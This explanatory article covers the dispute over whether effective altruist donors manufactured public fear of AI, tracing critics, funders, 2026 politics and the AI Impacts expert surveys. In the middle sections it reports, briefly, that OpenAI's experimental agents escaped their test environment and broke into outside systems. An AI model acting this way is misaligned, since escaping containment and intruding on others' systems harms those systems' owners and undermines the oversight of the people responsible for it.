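# Campaigns against AI safety organisations: the dispute over their surveys, media work and effective altruist funding

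## The organisations, their donors and the charge against them

AI safety organisations are research, policy, media and campaign bodies whose main purpose is to reduce severe risks from advanced artificial intelligence, including human extinction. Many take money from a small number of wealthy donors with ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that took shape at Oxford. Since 2023 critics have argued that these donors and organisations manufactured the public's fear of AI. The argument started in newsletters and the technology press, and by September 2026 it had reached the White House. *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (Yáñez-Richards, 2026) relays an Axios report that a memo circulating there attacked the movement as catastrophist and sect-like.

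### Effective altruism and its turn to AI

In *Effective Altruism*, the philosopher William MacAskill defines effective altruism (EA) as using evidence and reason to find out how to benefit others as much as possible, and then acting on the answer. He calls it a project and not a set of moral commitments, so members can disagree completely about what to fund. It starts from Peter Singer's 1972 argument that anyone who would ruin their clothes to save a drowning child should also give up comforts to save lives far away, as AFP summarises it in an explainer for The Standard. In 2007 Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left finance to start GiveWell, which compares charities by measured results. Two years later MacAskill and Toby Ord launched Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give at least a tenth of their income. The movement's best-known product is malaria bednets, which by GiveWell's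 figures save a child's life for about $5,500. *Effective altruism in depth*, the movement's own introduction, says that members choosing between causes look for problems that are large, tractable and neglected.

Longtermism also counts people who do not exist yet. MacAskill proposed the word in October 2017, and in *‘Longtermism’* he settled on an informal definition, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. Strong longtermism makes it *the* key priority. The case for the strong version is largely arithmetic, and Thornley's *Summary* restates it from a paper by MacAskill and Hilary Greaves. If humanity has a 0.1 per cent chance of lasting another billion years, at ten billion lives a century, the expected number of future people is 100 trillion. Allowing for space settlement or digital minds, Greaves and MacAskill think 10<sup>24</sup> a reasonable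 minimum. On that figure, a $1.2 billion asteroid survey that cuts the chance of extinction this century by one in 300 billion yields about 300,000 expected lives per $100, compared with 0.025 for the best near-term charities. Multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous payoffs can look fanatical. Greaves and MacAskill count this among the most pressing objections and answer it only tentatively.

The related idea of existential risk is older. In 2013 Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, defined it as a risk of the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth, or of the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential". Extinction is therefore only one case: a future in which everybody survives under some irremediably bad order would also count. Bostrom put machine intelligence on his list of dangers, next to biotechnology and nanotechnology, and conceded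 that most of the risk may lie in speculative scenarios to which nobody can attach a precise probability. (Much of the later quarrel over surveys concerns what, if anything, expert opinion can put in that gap.)

Worry about existential risk does not require longtermism. MacAskill points out that if the risk of extinction this century is high enough, and cheap enough to reduce, the interests of people now alive are sufficient reason to act. Some of the political criticism does not address this argument. AFP reports in Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) that the White House memo accused the effective altruism movement of preferring "shrimp over families", but someone could find the movement's concern for shrimp absurd and still think that AI might kill people.

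Members of the EA movement, which was known for funding bednets, say they came to put AI first by applying the three tests. They reasoned that advanced AI could affect everyone alive now and in the future, and that hardly anyone was working on making it safe. The movement estimates that even now only a few thousand researchers work on alignment (getting AI systems to further human values), compared with hundreds of thousands or more who work on making systems more powerful. The rationalists, an online community around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky that shared many members with EA, had been making the case for AI safety since the 2000s. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought the argument to more readers in 2014. Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest funder, began paying for AI safety work in 2015.

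Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher and one of the main critics, argues in Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch* that AI was the real agenda from the beginning and that global poverty served to recruit people and raise money. She cites a long run of forum posts. In 2013 Yudkowsky valued the rest of EA mainly for bringing people into "the actual plot", and in 2015 the blogger Scott Alexander, who supported AI risk charities, agreed that members should be "kind of quiet about it" in public. These posts show that several influential people wanted to play down AI in public and that some members felt misled. They are weaker evidence for her larger conclusion that the founders planned from the start to deceive donors. One of her main pieces of evidence is a 2012 remark by MacAskill that newcomers tend to begin with poverty or animals and are often persuaded about existential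 risk later, which describes people changing their minds. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, also told AFP that global health has for many years received much more money than AI, so it was not a front in any financial sense.

### What the organisations do

AI safety groups differ a good deal in the work they do, and misleading people would mean something different for each. Critics often write about them as if they were a single group.

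Technical research groups study AI systems themselves. They include the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which the computer scientist Stuart Russell helped found, and METR, which measures what models can do. Policy institutes, such as the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, write proposals for governments. Pollsters and forecasters collect opinions. Rethink Priorities surveys the public, among much other work, and the Forecasting Research Institute asks specialists for probabilities. Media projects include Transformer, a publication on AI policy whose publisher, Tarbell, also supports journalists. Campaign groups such as Encode AI openly try to change law or opinion, as does the Future of Life Institute in much of its work. These categories overlap, and the Center for AI Safety, for example, describes its mission as research, field-building and advocacy.

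Other researchers can rerun a technical experiment or check a poll against other polls. Campaign groups openly try to persuade people, so showing that they do reveals little. The difficult cases are organisations that measure public opinion while hoping to change it, or that report on a field while depending on grants from it.

### Who pays

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna are the largest donors. Their foundation, Good Ventures, formed a partnership with GiveWell that grew into Open Philanthropy, which became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It described the change as part of an effort to bring in other donors, and reported having helped the couple give away over $4 billion (Coefficient Giving, 2025). The largest share of their giving has gone to global health, according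 to Forbes India's *Change agents*. The same profile reports that the couple's foundation gave to OpenAI's nonprofit in 2017 and that Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021, so for some years a leading funder of AI safety groups also owned part of an AI company. Tuna says they moved the Anthropic stake into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025, partly to dispel the perception of a conflict of interest.

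Jaan Tallinn, who helped develop Skype, co-founded the Future of Life Institute and gives largely through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The fund asks outside recommenders to read applications and propose grants. One recommender, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, warns in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (thezvi, 2025) that the process leaves too little time to investigate every promising applicant seriously. Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, is known in this field chiefly for a large gift of cryptocurrency to the Future of Life Institute in 2021.

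Sam Bankman-Fried was briefly among the movement's biggest donors. His exchange, FTX, collapsed in November 2022, and a court later sentenced him to 25 years in prison for fraud. Descriptions of who funds AI safety still mention him, and his FTX Future Fund did support groups that remain active. But FTX collapsed about three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and apart from grants he had already made, he paid for none of the campaigning that followed.

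The next large source of funding may be Anthropic's staff. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that all seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. Several have old ties to EA, though Dario and Daniela Amodei now keep their distance from it. Transformer discloses in the article that Coefficient Giving is its primary funder.

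### The two letters of 2023

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not pause quickly. The risks it cited ranged from propaganda and lost jobs to "loss of control of our civilization". More than 31,000 people signed the letter, and The Decoder listed Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of language models, among the early signatories.

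The Center for AI Safety followed on 30 May with its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement proposed no policy and, according to its preamble, was meant to show experts who took the danger seriously how many others did. Bengio signed again, with Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic; nobody from Meta's leadership did. The organisation's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) cited a recent poll in which 61 per cent of Americans believed AI threatened humanity's future. Critics object to advocacy groups using poll figures in this way to show that the public is on their side.

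At the time, though, suspicion fell on the companies. The Los Angeles Times (2023) asked in its headline whether the warning was a marketing ploy, the idea being that a company advertises its product's power by calling it dangerous. In the later version of the charge, philanthropists rather than companies stand to gain.

### The charge in four claims

David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, gave the charge its best-known form in November 2025. He held, as Fortune (2025) reported, that Americans' distrust of AI came not from fears about jobs or privacy but from a $1 billion plot by a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of EA billionaires. He leaned on Weiss-Blatt, who has mapped hundreds of organisations and traces much of their money to a small circle that includes Moskovitz, Tallinn and Buterin, according to a passage of the Fortune article that Briefly reproduced. Weiss-Blatt also contends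 that AI safety groups constantly study how to aim extinction messages at people by party, age, sex and education. Put together from these and similar pieces, the argument runs:

1. Surveys of experts and of the public overstate how worried people are about AI.
2. AI safety organisations engineer their messages, testing which wording works on whom.
3. A few donors linked to effective altruism pay for most of this.
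4. Therefore the public alarm is manufactured, and the people who raise it are unreliable.

The argument has two conclusions, one about what caused the public's opinion and one about whether to believe the people who voice it. Even if the surveys are inflated, the messages were tested and the donors are few, neither conclusion follows, because each needs a premise that the argument does not contain.

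Critics who call the alarm manufactured are claiming that people would be markedly less afraid without the spending. They need evidence that the messages reached a large audience and changed minds, and that other causes, such as what people have seen AI do at work or what the companies' own executives tell them, do not explain the fear just as well. Their argument also contains a tension, because if polls greatly exaggerate concern, there is less alarm for anyone to have manufactured. They could reply that inflated polls, once reported, frighten people who were calm before, but this further causal claim would need its own evidence.

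The organisations' methods do not show that they are unreliable either. A health department may test anti-smoking advertisements on focus groups to make them more persuasive, but smoking still causes cancer. Funding is a more serious reason for doubt, because people whose salaries depend on a conclusion may stop looking for reasons against it. Donors also seek out people who already agree with them, however. Yudkowsky was warning about superintelligence well before Open Philanthropy made its first AI grant, and Singer, in *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, traces the worry back to Alan Turing in the 1950s. The charge relies on an unstated assumption that these people would report something different if somebody else paid them, or nobody did. Even if everyone is honest, though, ten reports from ten groups that share one donor should count for less than ten from groups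 with nothing in common.

*How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, a recent student investigation in The Stanford Review, sets out to show that effective altruists exploited a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's experimental agents escaped their test environment and broke into outside systems. Some of the ties it found are substantial, such as Coefficient Giving's majority funding of the Forecasting Research Institute. Others amount to a past job or an account on an EA discussion forum. These ties are relevant to who spoke up after the incident and who paid them, but not to whether the agents escaped, which OpenAI itself disclosed.

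Each claim in the charge needs its own evidence. Whether surveys overstate concern depends on who answered and how the questions were worded, and can be tested by asking differently. The claim that messages were engineered can be checked against the organisations' message tests and what they then published. The claim about donors requires grant records and a defined total to compare them with, since "most of the funding" could refer to AI safety nonprofits or to everything the public hears about AI, a good part of which the industry pays for. Testing whether the campaigns manufactured concern requires comparing public opinion before and after them, among people they reached and people they did not. Reliability can be judged partly by track record. The Economist's leader writers, who are not effective altruists, concede in *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, published in Hindustan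 Times, that the movement's members have repeatedly been right about how fast AI would progress. That does not make them right about extinction, but it is a reason not to dismiss everything they say because of who pays them.

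## Who makes the charge, and how it reached the White House

In 2023, Nirit Weiss-Blatt wrote about the funding of AI safety to try to explain a year of frightening headlines and the proposals for regulation that came with them. Three years later, Trump administration officials were using a version of her argument against the head of an AI company. Writers, investors and officials each changed the argument as they adopted it, and most of them stood to gain from it.

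### Weiss-Blatt follows the money

Weiss-Blatt wrote a book on the "techlash", the turn of press and public against the large technology companies, and publishes a newsletter called AI Panic. *2023*, her article in Techdirt, starts its account of the scare with journalists. Soon after Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot in February 2023, the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose described how it had tried to break up his marriage. News outlets then competed for more alarming headlines, and in June Time magazine put the end of humanity on its cover. Weiss-Blatt then turns to donors. Using public grant records, she estimated that effective altruist organisations had put half a billion dollars into work on existential risk from AI since 2014. By her figures, Open Philanthropy supplied over 90 per cent of the Center for AI Safety's funds, and Elon Musk nearly 90 per cent of the Future of Life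 Institute's. She called the whole arrangement a well-oiled "x-risk" machine.

Roose's column came out before either of the open letters. So even in her own account, a very odd product and a competitive press helped cause the panic, as well as grants. Later versions of the charge mostly leave out the journalists.

By the end of 2024 she had raised her estimate to $1.6 billion and was describing a top-down movement backed by a few billionaires. Most of Techdirt's *2024* concerns legislation, and her case is stronger there. The Center for AI Safety had proposed a ban on open-source models trained with more than 10<sup>23</sup> floating-point operations (the number of arithmetic steps that training takes). Meta had already used more than that to train Llama 2, a model that anybody could download. People could object to outlawing an existing and apparently harmless model without believing in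 any conspiracy. Other campaigners wanted a 20-year pause.

But the same article is hard to reconcile with the idea of an all-powerful movement. Weiss-Blatt reported, with some satisfaction, that the panic had peaked and was receding. By her figures the movement had more money than ever, but it had just lost its main fight in the United States, when California's governor vetoed SB 1047. The bill would have made developers liable for certain harms, and several groups with effective altruist funding supported it. A lead author of the EU's AI Act was expressing regret about how far it reached, and the incoming Trump administration seemed less willing to listen to warnings of doom.

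Weiss-Blatt also worried about violence. The protest groups PauseAI and StopAI had said that they were non-violent and did not allow "even joking about violence". She thought this necessary but too weak, because some of their followers were toying with the idea of killing AI developers and only one would need to act. That is a reasonable worry about any movement that tells people the world is about to end, but it does not affect whether the warnings are true.

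She has her own interest in the dispute, because she has built a newsletter and a public reputation on the view that fear of AI is a panic. Some of the people she criticises have built their reputations on the opposite view.

### Sacks and The Dossier

David Sacks was an early PayPal executive and then a venture capitalist before he joined the administration. His "Doomer Industrial Complex" post drew on Weiss-Blatt, who had mostly argued that donors were buying influence over the press and regulation. As Roytburg (2025) reported in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, Sacks extended the argument to public opinion by comparing polls in China and the United States. He had long wanted the industry left unregulated, and he spoke both as an official defending that policy and as an investor whose industry stood to gain from it.

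A spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, which was about to become Coefficient Giving, replied that scientific and technological progress had greatly improved human life and that much of the funder's own work went into advancing it. The spokesperson added that AI had enormous potential but also carried unprecedented risks, as leaders of both parties recognised. This reply rebutted the idea that the funder dislikes technology, but it did not address Sacks's point, which was whether the grants had changed public opinion. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, came closer to that point when he told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, and not about the things that billionaires discuss. If he is right, the donors did not get the public opinion that Sacks says they paid for. Roytburg also mentions that Open Philanthropy had funded alignment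 research at OpenAI and Anthropic, which would be odd if it aimed to turn people against the industry.

In the months that followed, Sacks found a second source in The Dossier, a Substack publication strongly hostile to effective altruism, which ran two articles. The first described a group called Humans First as a fake grassroots organisation meant to win over the right. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* reports that the group did grow out of a Center for AI Safety project, with early money from Open Philanthropy. The second article accused the same donors of using child safety as a pretext to bring California-style AI regulation into Republican states. Sacks, who was still AI czar, shared the investigation on X and called Humans First "a censorship power play". By The Dossier's count, more than 21 million people saw the post. Musk then shared it and called the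 information troubling.

The Dossier celebrated all this in an article that also asks readers for paid subscriptions. It claimed in the headline to have the support of Marc Andreessen, one of the best-known investors in technology start-ups, but reported only his general opinions on regulation, such as his view that fifty different sets of state rules would kill start-ups. Andreessen and the publication both have obvious interests, but Musk's position is harder to explain. He had signed the 2023 pause letter and, if Weiss-Blatt's figures are right, had provided most of the funding for the organisation behind it, yet he also owns an AI company.

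### From the Hugging Face incident to Amodei's essay

Between July and September 2026, it became much harder for officials to treat warnings about AI as the work of outside pressure groups.

On 21 July OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed the break-in by OpenAI's agents. Two days later Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, cited the incident when he introduced an AI Kill Switch Act. On 28 July employees of the leading laboratories published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that asked the US government to support ways of deliberately slowing AI development. The Stanford Review counts 1,300 signatories. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports more than 1,100, including OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic.

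METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit that studies the safety of AI systems, published an independent investigation of the incident on 26 August. Critics soon noticed Redwood's funding. Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood runs on a $36 million grant and that Coefficient Giving is one of its funders.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He wrote on X that his employer and OpenAI were racing to superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Lichtenberg points out that more senior people had been giving similar warnings for years. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risk. Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days, compared with 6.1 million for Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 and about one million for Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026.

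The difference was partly that his colleagues backed him up. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent and said the company had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems. Politicians also responded quickly, including the Republican senator Ted Cruz, who called the risk "scary as hell". Lichtenberg thinks timing mattered most, though. Independent trackers first found a majority against data centres in February and March, and by September 77 per cent of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos survey were worried about higher electricity prices. Many people who read Coxon's post were therefore already annoyed with the AI industry for other reasons.

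Lichtenberg also suggests an availability cascade, Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a process in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep coming across it, and so more of them repeat it. This can happen with true claims as easily as with false ones, so the size of Coxon's audience isn't evidence that he was right or that there was a paid campaign.

The Stanford Review's writers think there was a coordinated campaign. They found that The Wall Street Journal had published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before he posted, and that his account was less than a week old and had no followers. Three accounts reposted him within 15 minutes, including that of Encode AI's general counsel.

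These details look like a planned launch, since newspapers do not interview unknown engineers by chance. But the timing of one interview is very weak evidence that effective altruists planned the whole sequence from July to September in advance. People who leave a company in protest often arrange press coverage beforehand, and Coxon could have done so without being involved in the employees' letter or Lieu's bill. The writers also concede that the proposed measures might well reduce existential risk.

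On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay urging the government and the American laboratories to jointly limit the pace of development. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk endorsed it within hours. Less than a week after a departing employee had demanded a slowdown, the heads of four leading AI companies said they supported one. This is probably the main reason the campaign against effective altruism peaked when it did.

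### The administration's attack

Trump answered that the danger was a hoax. Mother Jones' *The Trump administration’s hard-on for AI, explained* (2026) quotes a post in which he wrote that the people warning about AI were the same people who had warned about climate change, and that his readers would soon learn these people were working for others who did not have America's interests at heart. He did not name these others. Scribner's *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (2026) reports that he also assured Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, that "the robots will not be taking over".

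The Pentagon posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X, over a picture of Trump saluting. On 15 September Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a deep-rooted and "pretty dystopian" ideology. Singer believes this was the first public suggestion that effective altruism lay behind Amodei's call.

Right-wing accounts on X had raised the idea earlier. DataRepublican's *I mapped 25+ GB of Effective Altruism material. Here's what I learned* says they began asking whether the whole thing was a campaign almost as soon as Coxon had posted. One of them, Kevin Bass, traced funding and drew attention to METR, and as others joined in, they kept coming across the words "effective altruism". DataRepublican, who sells subscriptions, was about to publish a map of the network. Pentagon staff may have picked up the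 idea from these posts, though the only evidence is the timing. The New Republic's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* calls the department's slogan seemingly unprompted.

The department had its own dispute with Anthropic, which in February had refused to lift restrictions on using its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that work without human intervention. Singer suspects that this refusal is why the company became the target. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, has accused effective altruism of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to force the military into submission, which makes more sense as a complaint about the refusal than about warnings of extinction.

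Gold (2026) reported in *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* that by 17 September the attacks amounted to a meme campaign that cast effective altruists as the enemy. Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, gives two motives for the campaign. Officials feared that regulation would let China get ahead, and that a slowdown would bring down a stock market that AI shares had lifted. Attacking an unfamiliar movement was a way to discredit wider anxiety about AI before Congress legislated in response. The campaign does not seem to have worked, as Forlini found that hostility to AI had, if anything, grown since it began.

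The memo came next. Curi and Caputo (2026), who obtained a copy, reported on 24 September in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* that it had begun circulating inside the White House that week. Its author, a political adviser to Trump, did not work there. People have since called it "the White House memo", which makes it sound like a statement of policy. According to Singer, its title described it as an opposition research file, the kind of document campaign staff compile to damage a rival.

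The author claims that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and names Amodei among those who built the network. The evidence for what the author calls "the Anthropic knot" includes Amodei's sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, and her husband Holden Karnofsky, who once led a philanthropy that funded AI safety. These ties are real and relevant to judging how independent Anthropic and its sympathisers are from one another. Much of the rest concerns abortion, veganism and rights for digital minds, and Curi and Caputo note that the author does not directly connect any of it to Amodei. Singer complains that the author also dug up his most controversial ethical opinions, on matters outside effective altruism, without showing that they had influenced the movement. The Dossier's *What Is Effective Altruism* covers similar ground, including Singer's views on newborn infants and the welfare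 of shrimp. The two may simply have drawn on the same well-known quotations.

Both Amodeis have said they are not effective altruists. Curi and Caputo's sources gave a more practical reason for picking on Dario. They said that with midterm elections coming, his politics and his concern with safety made him an easy opponent. The timing was awkward for Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public. A Democratic donor who had invested in an AI company was also hostile, telling the two reporters that what effective altruists say about AI safety is "bullshit".

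### Critics who contradict one another

Weiss-Blatt belongs to a group of writers who see fear of AI as one more panic about a new technology. Sacks, Andreessen and the administration oppose regulation, so the claim that the panic was manufactured is useful to them. Other critics want more regulation and think talk of extinction hinders it.

Nicolas Kayser-Bril, head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that follows the use of automated decision-making in Europe, makes the case for this last view. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, starts with the tobacco companies, which from the 1950s answered evidence of harm by asking for more research. He argues that AI executives have found a better method, which is to talk about a catastrophe that might come one day, so that discrimination and deepfakes look minor and only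 the makers of the technology seem able to control it. His evidence is mostly about timing and conduct. Executives called for a pause in March 2023, while the EU was negotiating its AI Act, and none of them paused. That September the president of the European Commission repeated the wording of the extinction statement and, seconds later, praised the voluntary rules that American companies had designed.

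Kayser-Bril thinks executives are more likely to have noticed how well the story worked and used it than to have plotted it. But even an executive who sincerely feared the technology might have refused to pause alone while competitors carried on. AlgorithmWatch also has an interest in the dispute, because it works on the harm that automated systems do now and loses attention when politicians are thinking about extinction.

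Kayser-Bril's explanation of the alarm conflicts with Sacks's. Sacks holds that philanthropists spread fear to hobble the industry, while Kayser-Bril holds that the industry spread it to protect itself. Each can point to the 2023 extinction statement, which was organised by a nonprofit funded by Open Philanthropy and signed by the heads of three AI companies. The two accounts could be combined if donors paid for the message and companies then exploited it. Sacks could hardly accept this, because it would mean the companies he wants to free from regulation had helped deceive the public.

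Weiss-Blatt and Kayser-Bril also disagree about effects. Weiss-Blatt reports that Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute successfully pressed the EU to bring general-purpose AI into the AI Act, and she thinks the Act went too far. Kayser-Bril blames the same kind of talk for helping to weaken it. Campaigners may have got one clause added while companies got others weakened, but in that case neither critic is describing a campaign that simply got what it wanted.

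The accusations about ideology differ even more. Yáñez-Richards reports that Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer and a Trump ally, compared the concern with AI safety to Marxism-Leninism because in both an enlightened few claim to know where history is going and restrain everyone else for their own good. The New Republic, writing from the left, argues that effective altruism gives the very rich moral permission to pile up wealth and power, as Sam Bankman-Fried more or less admitted after his exchange collapsed. Sankar and The New Republic both dislike small groups that decide on other people's behalf, which is reasonable, but they have opposite ideas of whom this one serves.

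Weiss-Blatt wrote in December 2024 that the panic over AI had peaked and fallen. Eleven months later Sacks cited her research to argue that the same donors had turned Americans against AI. Fear may have risen again in between, but critics who say that money caused it need to explain why it fell while the funding continued.

This means that the appearances of the charge in Techdirt, a Pentagon post and AlgorithmWatch's newsletter don't corroborate one another, though it doesn't prove any particular critic wrong.

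### Replies from the movement and from outside it

The campaign continued through the autumn. The New York Post called effective altruism a "wacky cult" and the Daily Caller wrote of an AI doomsday cartel, according to the AFP report of 9 November in Khaleej Times. Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism told AFP that the movement's ideas were just strange enough for people to misunderstand them in good faith, and that its members could explain them better. He denied that effective altruism and AI safety are the same thing, but accepted that AI safety now gets the most emphasis.

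Sjir Hoeijmakers, who runs Giving What We Can, said it was good that the effective altruism movement has no leader, even if its story sometimes goes untold as a result. This partly answers the charge of coordination, because the movement has no headquarters that could direct a campaign, but large donors can still steer a field by choosing which organisations survive.

Singer is a less obvious defender than the memo's author supposed. He says that he has never been an AI doomer and has often criticised members of the effective altruism movement for paying too much attention to extinction. He cites a 2024 survey of about 1,850 people who identified with the movement, in which 61 per cent would have put its resources into relieving present suffering, human and animal, and 35 per cent into long-term causes, which then included AI safety. He admits that opinion has since moved towards AI. The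 survey is good evidence against the view that the whole movement exists to spread fear of AI, but it reveals little about the handful of donors Sacks's argument concerns. Singer objects mainly to the politics. He fears that Trump is making AI safety a partisan cause, as he did with climate change, and that this will rule out the international cooperation needed to control AI.

The Economist's leader in Hindustan Times calls the administration's attack too crude and says that opponents of AI doomerism find it easier to "play the nerd than the ball". But it also calls the movement dangerous. Effective altruists helped to start OpenAI and Anthropic so that people who understood the risks would control the technology, but they probably sped it up by adding competitors. The leader's writers also fear that many effective altruists in Silicon Valley believe only they can be trusted with AI, and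 that they may come to hold great power over it. This criticism does not depend on the public's alarm being false or paid for, and it is most serious if the alarm is justified, because control of the technology then matters a great deal.

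## Surveys of AI researchers and what their extinction figures show

Critics who say surveys overstate experts' fear of AI mostly mean one series, run by AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley. In January 2024, headlines reported that researchers saw a 5 per cent chance of AI wiping out humanity. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected complaints from researchers AI Impacts had invited to take part. Two had declined, and another had answered and regretted it.

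### How AI Impacts gets its figures

Katja Grace has led the survey four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Her team invites people who have recently published at leading AI venues, rather than deciding for itself who counts as an expert. In 2022 it took the authors from two machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, randomly assigned half of them to another survey team, and wrote to everyone in the remaining half whose address it could find. According to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the team contacted about 4,271 people, and 738 responded, some only in part.

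The team added four more venues for the 2023 survey. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report that they had 18,459 working email addresses and received 2,778 responses. They announced the survey in advance, sent at least four reminders and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". In a pilot, they offered $50 to one group and nothing to another. The group offered $50 responded at a much higher rate, so the team offered it to everyone.

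The software gives each participant a random selection of the questions, but everyone receives one about the long run. For that question, participants assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, then divide 100 per cent among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". In 2022 AI Impacts told participants to expect the survey to take about 15 minutes and asked for their "current best guesses".

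Near the end, respondents get one of three versions of a more direct question. The first is how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The second covers the same outcome, but only where it results from people's inability to control advanced AI. The third adds a 100-year limit to the first. AI Impacts used only the first two versions in 2022.

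The median is the middle answer when the answers are in order from lowest to highest. If seven people answer 0, 0, 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent, the median is 5. The mean is about 12, because the 50 per cent answer raises it. A median of 5 per cent means that at least half of the respondents gave 5 per cent or more. It doesn't mean that they agree on 5 per cent, and it isn't calculated from a model of what AI will do.

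### What the respondents answered

In 2022 respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a median probability of 5 per cent and a mean of 14 per cent. About 48 per cent of them gave it at least a 10 per cent chance, while a quarter gave it no chance. In 2023 the median was still 5 per cent, but the mean fell to 9 per cent and the share giving at least a 10 per cent chance fell to 38 per cent.

This fall counts against the view that campaigners frightened the experts. Between the two surveys, OpenAI released ChatGPT, both open letters appeared and the press ran a year of alarming headlines, yet researchers became slightly less worried on this question. The wider choice of venues probably doesn't explain the fall, since respondents from the two original conferences gave much the same answers as everyone else.

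About two thirds of the 2023 respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. When asked to what extent people's concerns about future risks came from misunderstanding AI research, 55 per cent answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". Critics of AI safety organisations seldom quote that figure, although it could support their case.

The fourth survey went out in December 2024, but AI Impacts did not publish the results until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the team wrote to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 responses, of which it kept 1,580 after removing those from people it had invited by mistake. On the first version of the extinction question, the median was now 10 per cent and the mean 18.3 per cent. With all three versions pooled, 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance and 26 per cent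 gave at least a 25 per cent chance.

| | 2022 | 2023 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contacted | about 4,271 | 18,459 | 19,874 |
| Responded | 738 (17%) | 2,778 (15%) | 2,052 (10%) |
| Median chance of extinction or similar disempowerment, first version | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Year with even odds that machines can do every task | 2060 | 2047 | 2042 |
| Year with even odds that machines can do every occupation | 2164 | 2116 | 2098 |

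Most of the doubling in the median over 14 months comes from rounding. People tend to answer 5 or 10 per cent and seldom anything in between, so the median jumps from 5 to 10 as soon as half of them say 10 or more. Across the three versions in 2023, about 47 per cent of respondents answered 10 per cent or higher, compared with 51 per cent in the later survey. That is a real but modest rise among the people who answered, and a smaller fraction of those invited answered the second time.

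### The researchers who did not answer

More than four in five of the people AI Impacts contacted never replied. If they are less worried about extinction than those who did, the published figures are too high, a problem survey researchers call nonresponse bias. When Bostrom and Müller wrote to highly cited AI researchers for an earlier survey, which Bostrom used in his 2014 book, they warned that the results would reflect researchers' actual views only "if we get nearly everybody to express their opinion". *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Bostrom and Müller, 2025) reproduces the letter.

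A simple calculation shows how far non-response could skew a survey's result. Suppose a fraction *r* of the people invited respond, and a share *p* of those who respond hold some view. If none of the non-respondents hold it, the true share among everyone invited is *r* × *p*. If all of them do, it is *r* × *p* + (1 − *r*).

For 2022, *r* is 0.173, and *p*, the share of respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 10 per cent, is 0.48. The lower bound is 0.173 × 0.48, or about 8 per cent, and the upper bound is 0.083 + 0.827, or 91 per cent. Strictly, the range is a little wider, because only 559 of the 738 respondents answered that question. The 2023 survey gives 6 to 91 per cent, and the December 2024 survey gives 5 to 95 per cent. Without further assumptions, we can therefore learn very little from these surveys about how common the view is among the researchers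 AI Impacts invited.

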